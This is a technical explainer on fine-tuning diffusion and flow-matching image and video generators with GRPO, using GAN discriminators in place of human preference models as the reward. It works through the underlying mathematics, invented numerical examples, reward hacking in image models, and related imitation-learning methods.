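# Discriminators as reward models for fine-tuning image and video generators without human preference labels

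## How image and video generators are tuned with a reward

An image or video generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt, and sometimes a starting picture, into a new image or clip. It first learns from a very large collection of captioned material. Developers then usually fine-tune it, training it for a shorter time to improve a quality that the collection did not reliably teach, such as close agreement with the prompt or natural motion. One way to fine-tune is to score every output and adjust the generator so that its outputs score higher. This score is called the reward. It often comes from a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs. It can also come from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell a chosen set of reference examples from the generator's output. With a discriminator, people don't have to compare pairs, but the reward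 depends on the chosen references, and the generator can learn to exploit the classifier.

### From noise to an image

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both learn to remove noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set out the flow-matching version. Training takes a real image $x_0$ and a sample of pure random noise $x_1$, and mixes them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

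$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the prompt, and predicts the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the image toward the noise. The loss is the squared error of this prediction. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$, computes the network's velocity, moves the sample a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats until $t$ reaches 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the open image model in their experiments, takes 40 such steps by default. Diffusion models mix image and noise in other proportions and commonly predict the noise instead of the velocity. This difference matters little in practice, because a sampling step has the same form in both, as Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *DanceGRPO*. Each step adds the network's output times the change in noise level to the current sample.

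Many of these models denoise latents instead of pixels. An encoder compresses images or videos into a latent, a smaller array of numbers, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. In video models such as Wan and HunyuanVideo, the encoder compresses time as well as space, which keeps the computation for long clips manageable. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Video Generation Models* that this makes fine temporal detail harder to access and motion harder to control precisely during fine-tuning. Small errors in single frames also accumulate over a clip, and reliable supervision for motion is scarce and expensive.

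### Denoising as a series of decisions

Training on noisy mixtures teaches a generator to reproduce the range of images in its data, but users mostly want a narrower range. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used file size as a test case. Captions rarely mention file size, so users cannot request it through a prompt, but a program can measure it easily.

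The method treats denoising as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a policy chooses actions and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The policy is the generator, written $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$, where $\theta$ is its parameters, $c$ is the prompt, and $t$ now counts whole steps down from $T$ to 0. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score $r(x_0,c)$ of the finished image.

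The point of cutting the process up like this is that nobody can compute exactly how probable a finished image is under a diffusion model. A single step is much easier. With the usual random samplers each step is a draw from a Gaussian, a bell curve whose centre the network sets and whose width the sampler fixes, so its probability has a simple formula. That is enough for a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

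The algorithm generates an image, scores it, and adjusts the network so that every step on the way to that image becomes more likely, in proportion to the score. It needs only the score, not any knowledge of how the scorer works, so Black and colleagues could use the same algorithm with rewards based on JPEG file size, an aesthetic predictor, and a vision-language model's description of the picture.

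### One GRPO update, worked through

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) came to image generation from language models and is now the common way to apply policy gradients there. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers in the line of work that followed Flow-GRPO. GRPO compares each image's reward with the average for a group of images generated from the same prompt, whereas older policy-gradient methods often train a second network to estimate the expected reward.

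Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle against a white wall" and the generator makes four images. The rewards below are invented, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | +0.07 | +1.4 |
| B | 0.31 | +0.01 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.29 | −0.01 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.23 | −0.07 | −1.4 |

The last column is the advantage, the quantity that sets the direction and size of each image's update:

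$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the group size, four in the example. The update makes the denoising steps that led to A more likely and those that led to D less likely, and it barely changes the likelihood of those that led to B and C. Every step in an image's path receives the same advantage, which is crude because early steps determine the composition and late steps the detail. Much of the later literature tries to divide the credit among the steps more accurately.

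Generating images is expensive, so training often takes several updates from one batch. After the first of these the generator is no longer quite the one that made the images. GRPO tracks the change with a probability ratio for each step of each image:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)}{p_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)}$$

A ratio of 1.3 means that the current generator is 1.3 times as likely to take that step as the generator that produced the batch. The full objective, which training maximises, is

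$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow band around 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if the ratio for a step of image A has risen to 1.3, the unclipped term is $1.3\times1.4 = 1.82$ and the clipped term is $1.2\times1.4 = 1.68$. The minimum is 1.68, a constant, so its gradient is zero and the step is not reinforced further. For image D, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. If D's ratio has instead risen to 1.3, the minimum is the unclipped value of −1.82, so the gradient still lowers the ratio. On the first update from a fresh batch, every ratio equals 1 and clipping does nothing. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes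 that a strictly on-policy run, with new images for every update, reduces GRPO to an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty. The band can be very narrow in practice; Black and colleagues, who used the same clipping before GRPO was applied to images, set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001.

The final term, the KL penalty, measures how far the generator's step probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before fine-tuning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

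Dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences in reward into large advantages. If the four rewards were 0.307, 0.301, 0.299 and 0.293, the advantages would be exactly the same as before, although the scores barely differ. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and argue that it drives the generator to optimise for noise and small biases in the scorer. They replace each score with the share of pairwise comparisons that the image wins within its group. If the comparisons rank four images consistently, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which normalise to about ±1.34 and ±0.45. The updates are therefore about as large as before, so any benefit must come from the order of the images being more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

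### Why sampling has to be random

A group of samples is useful to GRPO only if the samples differ. Flow-matching models normally sample by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), $dx_t = v_t\,dt$, which is deterministic, so the starting noise fixes the whole path. Liu and colleagues identify two problems for GRPO. First, the ratio requires a probability for each step, which takes a lot of computation to obtain under deterministic dynamics. Second, reinforcement learning requires exploration, but the samples can vary only through their starting noise.

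Flow-GRPO replaces the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise at each step:

$$dx_t = \Big[v_\theta(x_t,t) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw$$

The term $\sigma_t\,dw$ adds noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The extra term inside the brackets compensates for this noise, so at every noise level the samples keep the distribution they had under the ODE, although individual paths are now random. Each step is now a Gaussian draw, so we can compute the probability used in the ratio.

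Xue and colleagues made a similar change for both diffusion and flow models. They also gave all images in a group the same starting noise, because different starting noise led to unstable training and reward hacking in their video runs. With an ODE, samples from the same prompt and starting noise would be identical, so all the variation within a group comes from the SDE.

The Gaussian form also makes the KL penalty cheap. It becomes a weighted squared distance between two velocity predictions:

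$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\Delta t}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big)^2\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

It is less clear whether the penalty is worth using. Xue and colleagues found that omitting it made little difference to performance, so they leave it out by default. When Liu and colleagues trained on the preference model PickScore without it, image quality held up but the variety of the images collapsed. With a suitable penalty, they reached the same reward and kept image quality, but training took longer. These findings may be compatible, since a model that scores one image at a time cannot measure whether the images have all become alike.

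Flow-GRPO saves computation by using only 10 denoising steps to generate training images, instead of the 40 used for final images. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark that automatically checks object counts, colours and positions. Accuracy at rendering text rose from 59% to 92%. The rewards for these tasks come from rules with a right answer, but beauty and realism have no such rule, so the scorer for them has to be learned.

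### Preference models

The usual learned scorer is a preference model. People see two images for the same prompt and pick one. The model is a network $r(c,x)$ that takes a prompt and an image and returns a number, and training should give the winner $x_w$ a higher number than the loser $x_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, links the scores to the choices:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\big)$$

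Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 (it is unrelated to the noise strength $\sigma_t$). If the two scores are equal, the model gives the winner a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Adding a constant doesn't affect GRPO either, because GRPO subtracts the group mean.

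PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) both start from CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and train it further on people's choices between images. ImageReward does the same with a similar network, BLIP. All three need many human comparisons before they can be used to fine-tune a generator.

### Alternatives to the policy gradient

The simplest alternative is supervised fine-tuning on selected samples, which needs no new training method. The generator makes many images, a scorer or a person keeps the best, and ordinary denoising training continues on those alone. Black and colleagues tested a version that generated 10,000 images per round and kept the top tenth for each prompt. It improved the rewards, but the policy gradient did better on all three tasks they compared (high compressibility, low compressibility and aesthetic score). This is partly because the denoising loss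 only bounds the likelihood of an image, so weighting it by reward optimises the reward very approximately.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, drops the separate scorer and trains the generator on the pairs themselves. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the motives: reinforcement learning is unstable, needs fresh samples for every update, and requires several large models in memory at once. For a preferred image $x_+$ and a rejected one $x_-$ the loss is

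$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_+\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_+\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_-\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_-\mid c)}\Big)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the score with the generator's log-probability relative to a reference copy. That log-probability is not available exactly for diffusion models, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. The loss trains the generator to reduce its denoising error, relative to the reference copy's, more on the preferred image than on the rejected one.

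A third approach backpropagates the score through the sampling steps into the generator's weights. This is possible because most learned scorers are neural networks, so one can compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the score. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) did this with DRaFT, described in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. Gradients could explode when passed through all 50 sampling steps, and passing them through only the last step or last few steps worked better. On an aesthetic score, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than the policy gradient method of Black and colleagues. The images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. DRaFT also needs a differentiable reward, and Xue and colleagues object that storing the reward model's gradients requires a lot of memory for video.

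Xue and colleagues compared several of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with HPS as the reward. The untuned model scored 0.239. Their GRPO variant reached 0.365, a reward-backpropagation method called ReFL 0.357, the older policy gradient 0.297 and DPO 0.241. They were testing their own method against others and measured the results with the same reward used for training, so the scores show how much each method raises that reward but are much weaker evidence of which images people would prefer.

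### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a generator raises its reward without improving what the reward was supposed to measure, or while damaging it. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro with HPS as the only reward. Janus-Pro builds an image piece by piece instead of denoising it, and HPS tends to favour vivid colour. The score rose, but the images became over-saturated and unrealistic, and their objects matched the prompt less well. Shortly after 1,200 training steps, the metrics collapsed. Wang and colleagues report the same over-saturation in a GRPO-trained image model, so the effect is not limited to one generator.

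This can also happen when the scorer is not a preference model. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for pictures that a vision-language model classified as showing the requested number of animals. The generator began adding text resembling the number to the image. One result shows the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

In both cases the scorer stayed fixed while the generator changed. The scorer had been trained on people's choices between images from earlier generators, and nobody collected new choices for the strange images that the tuned generator produced. A scorer that kept training on the generator's latest output might learn to give over-saturated images lower scores.

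### The adversarial network and its classifier

Such a scorer has existed since 2014, when Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of two networks in competition. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ looks at an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. They share one objective and pull it in opposite directions:

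$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathrm{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator raises this quantity by giving real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. The generator lowers it by making images that the discriminator classifies as real. Training alternates between the two, so if the generator exploits a flaw in the discriminator, the discriminator can learn to detect this in its next round of training. The discriminator's loss resembles the Bradley–Terry loss in using a sigmoid and a logarithm, but its labels record whether an image is real or generated instead of which image a person chose. In the ideal case, the discriminator's score therefore reflects how much more common an image is among the real examples than in the generator's output.

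Joining this classifier to a diffusion model is not a new idea. Fan and Lee (2023), in *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning*, were by their own account the first to train diffusion models with reinforcement learning at all, and their reward came from a critic, a discriminator that outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[f_\alpha(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathrm{data}}[f_\alpha(x)]$$

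The critic $f_\alpha$ learns to give generated images higher values than real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that get lower values. Fan and Lee proved that, if the critic is always optimal for the current generator, the gradient of this objective equals a policy gradient whose reward is the negative of the critic's value. They retrained the critic as the generator changed. They wanted to make sampling faster, and after fine-tuning, a sampler with 10 steps matched or beat the quality of one with 1,000.

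Black and colleagues adopted the derivation a few months later and extended it to any reward, and much of the work since then has used preference models as the reward. When an adversarial network's classifier replaces the preference model in fine-tuning a large modern generator, the central questions are whether rewarding resemblance to chosen references leads to images and videos that people find better, and whether training stays stable when the classifier may also be changing.

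## What a discriminator's score measures

A discriminator's best estimate of where an image came from depends only on how common the image is in the reference set and in the generator's output. Let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among the references and $p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)$ its probability in the generator's output. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, derived the ideal classifier from the adversarial objective, which can take the form of a sum over all possible images:

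$$\sum_x \Big[\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)\Big]$$

If $D$ can take any value at one image regardless of its value at the others, each term has its own maximum. The derivative with respect to $D(x)$ is zero when $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)/D(x) = p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)/(1-D(x))$, which gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)}$$

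An image that is equally common in both collections gets 0.5. The logit, the raw score before the sigmoid, is $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. Here the two denominators cancel:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,D^*(x) = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)}$$

The ideal logit is therefore a log density ratio. It is positive for images that are more common among the references than among the generator's outputs, and negative for images that the generator makes too often.

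Suppose, with invented numbers, that every image belongs to one of three types.

| Type | Share of references | Share of generator's output | $D^*$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Glossy renders | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| Pencil sketches | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

A real discriminator scores individual images, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Likelihood, beauty and the prompt

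A discriminator's score measures how much the generator underproduces a kind of image, not how typical the image is of the references. Renders are more common than sketches among the references, but their logit is about 1.5 lower because the generator already makes far too many of them. The score can change when the generator changes, even if the image and the references stay the same.

Beauty affects the score only through the choice of references. If the references were blurry snapshots, an ideal discriminator would reward blur. Good references don't entirely solve the problem, because the renders would still score −0.85 even if they included the most attractive images of all.

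Whether the score reflects agreement with the prompt depends on whether the discriminator receives the prompt. If it receives the prompt $c$ along with the image, and both collections contain the same prompts in the same proportions, the derivation gives $\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x\mid c)}$. If it receives only the image, it can compare only how common each kind of image is in the two collections. Suppose 50% of the prompts ask for a photograph, 30% for a render and 20% for a sketch, and the reference images all comply. A generator that ignored its prompts and picked types at random in those proportions would match the reference shares exactly. The image-only discriminator would output 0.5 for every image, although only 38% of the generated images would be of the requested type ($0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2$).

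Such a reward can also favor images that don't match the prompt. With the original shares, a photograph scores 0.92 and a sketch 0.69 even when the prompt asks for a sketch. GRPO compares images made from the same prompt, so it would reinforce the photograph.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an image-only discriminator in one version of its method, Adv-GRPO. The discriminator is a small classification head on top of DINO, a pretrained vision network that takes no text, yet the paper reports better agreement with prompts. A plausible explanation is that some failures to follow a prompt leave visible faults, such as garbled lettering or a half-formed object. The reference images come from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, which made eight for each prompt, and the discriminator can learn that these faults are rarer among them without access to the prompt.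 It can't detect a well-drawn image of the wrong thing this way.

### Training against a frozen discriminator

If the discriminator stays frozen and there is no KL penalty, the generator maximizes its reward by producing only photographs, which score highest. Its average logit starts at −0.34. Perfectly matching the mix of image types in the reference set would raise that average to 0.34, but collapsing to only photographs would raise it further, to 0.92.

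Maximising any reward puts all the probability on the top-scoring outputs, because any probability elsewhere lowers the average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen in language models even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

A KL penalty changes the optimum. With a coefficient $\beta$ and the original generator as the reference copy, the objective for a new distribution $\pi$ is

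$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{gen}})$$

To find its maximum, define a target distribution

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(x)$ and substituting it into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

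A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives this proof for language models that learn from demonstrations. With the ideal logit as the reward, the target becomes

$$\pi^*(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=1$ the generator's own probabilities cancel, and the result is exactly the reference distribution. Other values miss it:

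| KL coefficient | Photographs | Renders | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.072 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.500 | 0.154 |

Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 squares the density ratio, which overcorrects the generator, while setting it to 2 takes the ratio's square root, which corrects the generator only partially. With a preference model, no value of $\beta$ is special in this sense, because the scale of the model's scores has no fixed relation to the generator's probabilities.

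Setting $\beta$ to 1 in a GRPO run does not guarantee this result. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which changes their scale relative to the penalty, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that GRPO and similar methods only approximate the objective above. The formula also multiplies everything by $p_{\mathrm{gen}}$, so if the original generator never drew sketches, their share would stay at zero however high they scored.

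### Training against an updated discriminator

Suppose the generator has overshot to shares of 0.703 photographs, 0.072 renders and 0.225 sketches. The frozen discriminator still gives photographs 0.92 and renders −0.85, so without a penalty it would push the generator further in the same direction. A discriminator retrained on the new output would give photographs −0.34, renders 1.42 and sketches −0.12. Renders score highest because they are now scarce, and the next update increases their share. When the shares match the references, every logit is zero and every image in a group has the same reward, so the reward no longer changes the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the data if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the generator's updates are small enough.

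The reward curve therefore has to be read differently depending on whether the discriminator is updated or frozen. With an ideal updated discriminator, the average logit of the generator's images equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{gen}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $p_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is now the current generator's distribution. In the example, this average starts at −0.34 and can never rise above zero. With a frozen discriminator, it can climb to 0.92, even though a generator that matched the reference distribution perfectly would average only 0.34.

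The KL penalty also has a different effect when the discriminator is kept up to date. Even if the discriminator is ideal, a penalty toward the original generator prevents the fine-tuned generator from ever matching the reference distribution. At $\beta=1$, the generator settles at shares proportional to $\sqrt{p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,p_{\mathrm{gen}}}$, where $p_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the original generator's share. These shares are 0.345, 0.500 and 0.154, the same as a frozen discriminator gives with a coefficient of 2. A coefficient of 1 makes the frozen method exact but leaves the updated method well short of the references.

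For video, *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using real data as the anchor instead of the original generator. Its target is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. With the logits from the first table and $\beta=1$, this target would overshoot to 0.703, 0.072 and 0.225. But *SHIFT* updates its discriminators, and as their logits approach zero, the target returns to the data distribution.

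A discriminator that is updated alongside the generator no longer provides a useful reward once training reaches its optimum. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that the classifier then returns 0.5 for both the examples and the imitations. Its scores are also tied to the generator it was trained against, whereas a developer can reuse a preference model on another generator.

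### What the derivation assumes

Fine-tuning makes the generator match the references exactly only if the classifier is perfect. An exercise in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) makes this condition explicit by letting the value of $D$ vary independently at every image. A real network has limited capacity and shares its weights across all images. Suppose it can recognise sketches but can't tell photographs from renders. It then gives photographs and renders the same logit, −0.12, because their combined share is 0.8 among the references and 0.9 in the output. Fine-tuning with $\beta=1$ brings sketches to the correct 0.2, but photographs end at 0.18 and renders at 0.62. The generator matches the references only in the features the classifier can distinguish.

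What the score measures also depends on the training loss. Mao and colleagues train their DINO head with a hinge loss, which stops rewarding the classifier for scores beyond +1 on references and −1 on generated images. The ideal score under this loss is +1 wherever the references are more common and −1 wherever the generator's images are. Photographs and sketches would both score +1, so the score wouldn't show the size of the ratio. Fan and Lee's critic doesn't estimate a log ratio either, because its loss separates the average scores of the two collections.

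Unequal class sizes do less harm. If training uses $n_{\mathrm{ref}}$ references and $n_{\mathrm{gen}}$ generated images, the ideal logit becomes

$$\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x)} + \log\frac{n_{\mathrm{ref}}}{n_{\mathrm{gen}}}$$

If the discriminator is trained on three generated images for every reference, each logit falls by 1.10. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so using the logits as rewards leads to the same updates. However, a logit of zero no longer indicates a perfect match, which now gives $D = 0.25$ instead of 0.5. If the reward is $D$ itself, the gaps between rewards also change, with the three values going from 0.71, 0.30 and 0.67 to 0.45, 0.13 and 0.40.

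The amount of data is the hardest condition to meet. The theory assumes a discriminator trained to its optimum, but training one that far on finite data risks overfitting. A large network could memorise a thousand reference images, scoring them near 1 and everything else near 0. All generated images would then score about equally badly, even those a person could not distinguish from the references. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) calls a classifier trained on a finite dataset an empirical discriminator, to separate it from the ideal one. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that training the discriminator to completion on finite data would overfit, and their experiments used one discriminator step for each generator step.

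### Which form of the score to use

The reward can be $D$, $\log D$, $-\log(1-D)$ or the logit, which is the sum of $\log D$ and $-\log(1-D)$. All four rise with the density ratio, so they rank images identically. With a frozen discriminator and no KL penalty, they all lead to a generator that makes only photographs. But the differences in reward between images depend on which form is used, and with a KL penalty these differences determine the result. The last column applies the earlier formula with $\beta=1$.

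| Reward | Photographs | Renders | Sketches | Resulting shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.26, 0.61, 0.13 |
| $\log D$ | −0.34 | −1.20 | −0.41 | 0.34, 0.50, 0.16 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.25 | 0.36 | 1.10 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.15 |
| Logit | 0.92 | −0.85 | 0.69 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |

Only the logit recovers the reference distribution. Using $-\log(1-D)$ gives an equal mixture of the generator and reference distributions, because $p_{\mathrm{gen}}/(1-D^*)$ equals $p_{\mathrm{ref}}+p_{\mathrm{gen}}$. $\log D$ flattens once an image clearly resembles the references, $-\log(1-D)$ flattens when it clearly does not, and $D$ flattens in both cases. Ye and colleagues use the logit because it flattens in neither case, and they clip it to a fixed range so that extreme values can't dominate.

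With an ideal, updated discriminator, all four forms give every sample the same reward once the distributions match, but they differ in how they reduce the mismatch. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists the measure of mismatch that each form except the plain $D$ reduces. The logit reduces the KL divergence from the generator to the references, and $-\log(1-D)$ reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average.

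Most experiments comparing ways to turn a discriminator's output $D$ into a reward come from adversarial imitation learning, in which a simulated robot or game player learns to copy recorded expert behaviour. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks. The logit worked best when the demonstrations came from another trained agent, and $-\log(1-D)$ worked best when they came from people. $\log D$ was slightly worse overall.

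Part of the difference came from the sign of the reward rather than from imitation. $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so an agent earns more by keeping an episode going, while $\log D$ is always negative and favours ending it early. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had identified this kind of bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. In Orsini and colleagues' tasks with variable episode lengths, $-\log(1-D)$ had a large advantage, which disappeared when they added a correction for early endings. The sign shouldn't matter for an image generator, which normally takes the same number of denoising steps for every sample.

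Chirra and colleagues searched for a better formula by having a language model propose variations on the known ones, then training agents on a simple video game with each of 200 candidates. The best was $0.5\,\sigma(\ell)\,(\tanh \ell+1)$, where $\ell$ is the logit and $\sigma$ the sigmoid. It is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 and would give the three types 0.62, 0.05 and 0.53. On that game, the agent's behaviour ended up 20% closer to the expert's than with $-\log(1-D)$, the best of the standard forms. They attribute this to the limited range and to near-zero rewards for very poor behaviour. A limited range alone is not enough, because the plain sigmoid, which equals $D$, did worst of the three S-shaped curves they compared. The new formula also has no convergence guarantee, and results from games and simulated robots are only weak evidence about images. For image generators, the logit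 has the clearest theoretical case, but it is exact only for an optimal discriminator, which nobody has in practice.

### Earlier uses of a discriminator as a reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method now usually called GAIL. It repeats three steps: run the current policy, update the discriminator to separate the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and take a policy-gradient step that lowers the discriminator's cost. A limit on the KL divergence keeps each policy step small. In the paper, $D$ is the probability that the behaviour came from the learner, so the cost $\log D$ corresponds to a reward of $-\log(1-D)$ under the reversed labels used here. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while supervised copying never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

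Ho and Ermon did not want an exact match with the recorded data because, in a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most of the situations and actions that the expert might produce. Exact matching would rule all of these out. Exactly matching a reference set of images would have the same problem, since the set contains only a tiny part of what its makers would accept.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed what kind of reward is hidden in the logit. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. In its maximum-entropy form, it assumes that the expert produces $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{-c(x)}$, where $c$ is an unknown cost. Finn and colleagues built the generator's known density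 $q$ into the discriminator:

$$D(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c(x)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c(x)} + q(x)}$$

The network then has to learn only the cost, and the discriminator is optimal when $\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c(x)}$ equals the density of the expert data. A generator that maximises the logit minimises this cost and maximises its own entropy, a measure of variety. In the three-type example, the logit is $\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which would rank renders above sketches, minus $\log p_{\mathrm{gen}}$, which corrects for what the generator already makes. Separating the two terms would give a reward that remains useful after training, but it requires the generator's density, which takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model. Finn and colleagues note that an ordinary discriminator, such as GAIL's, leaves the cost implicit and impossible to recover.

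In SeqGAN, another method from 2016, the reward for a generated sequence is the discriminator's estimated probability that the sequence is real. This is the plain $D$ in the table above.

*Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) brought the idea to images with SPIRAL, an agent trained to paint with a simulated brush. Its policy chooses strokes, and a painting program renders them. Ganin and colleagues could not backpropagate through the program, so they used a policy gradient. The reward was zero until the last stroke, when it was the discriminator's score for the finished picture. The discriminator kept training on new pictures. They used a Wasserstein critic as the discriminator because the original adversarial objective was hard to optimise. The critic's score is therefore unbounded, like Fan and Lee's, and is not a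 log density ratio.

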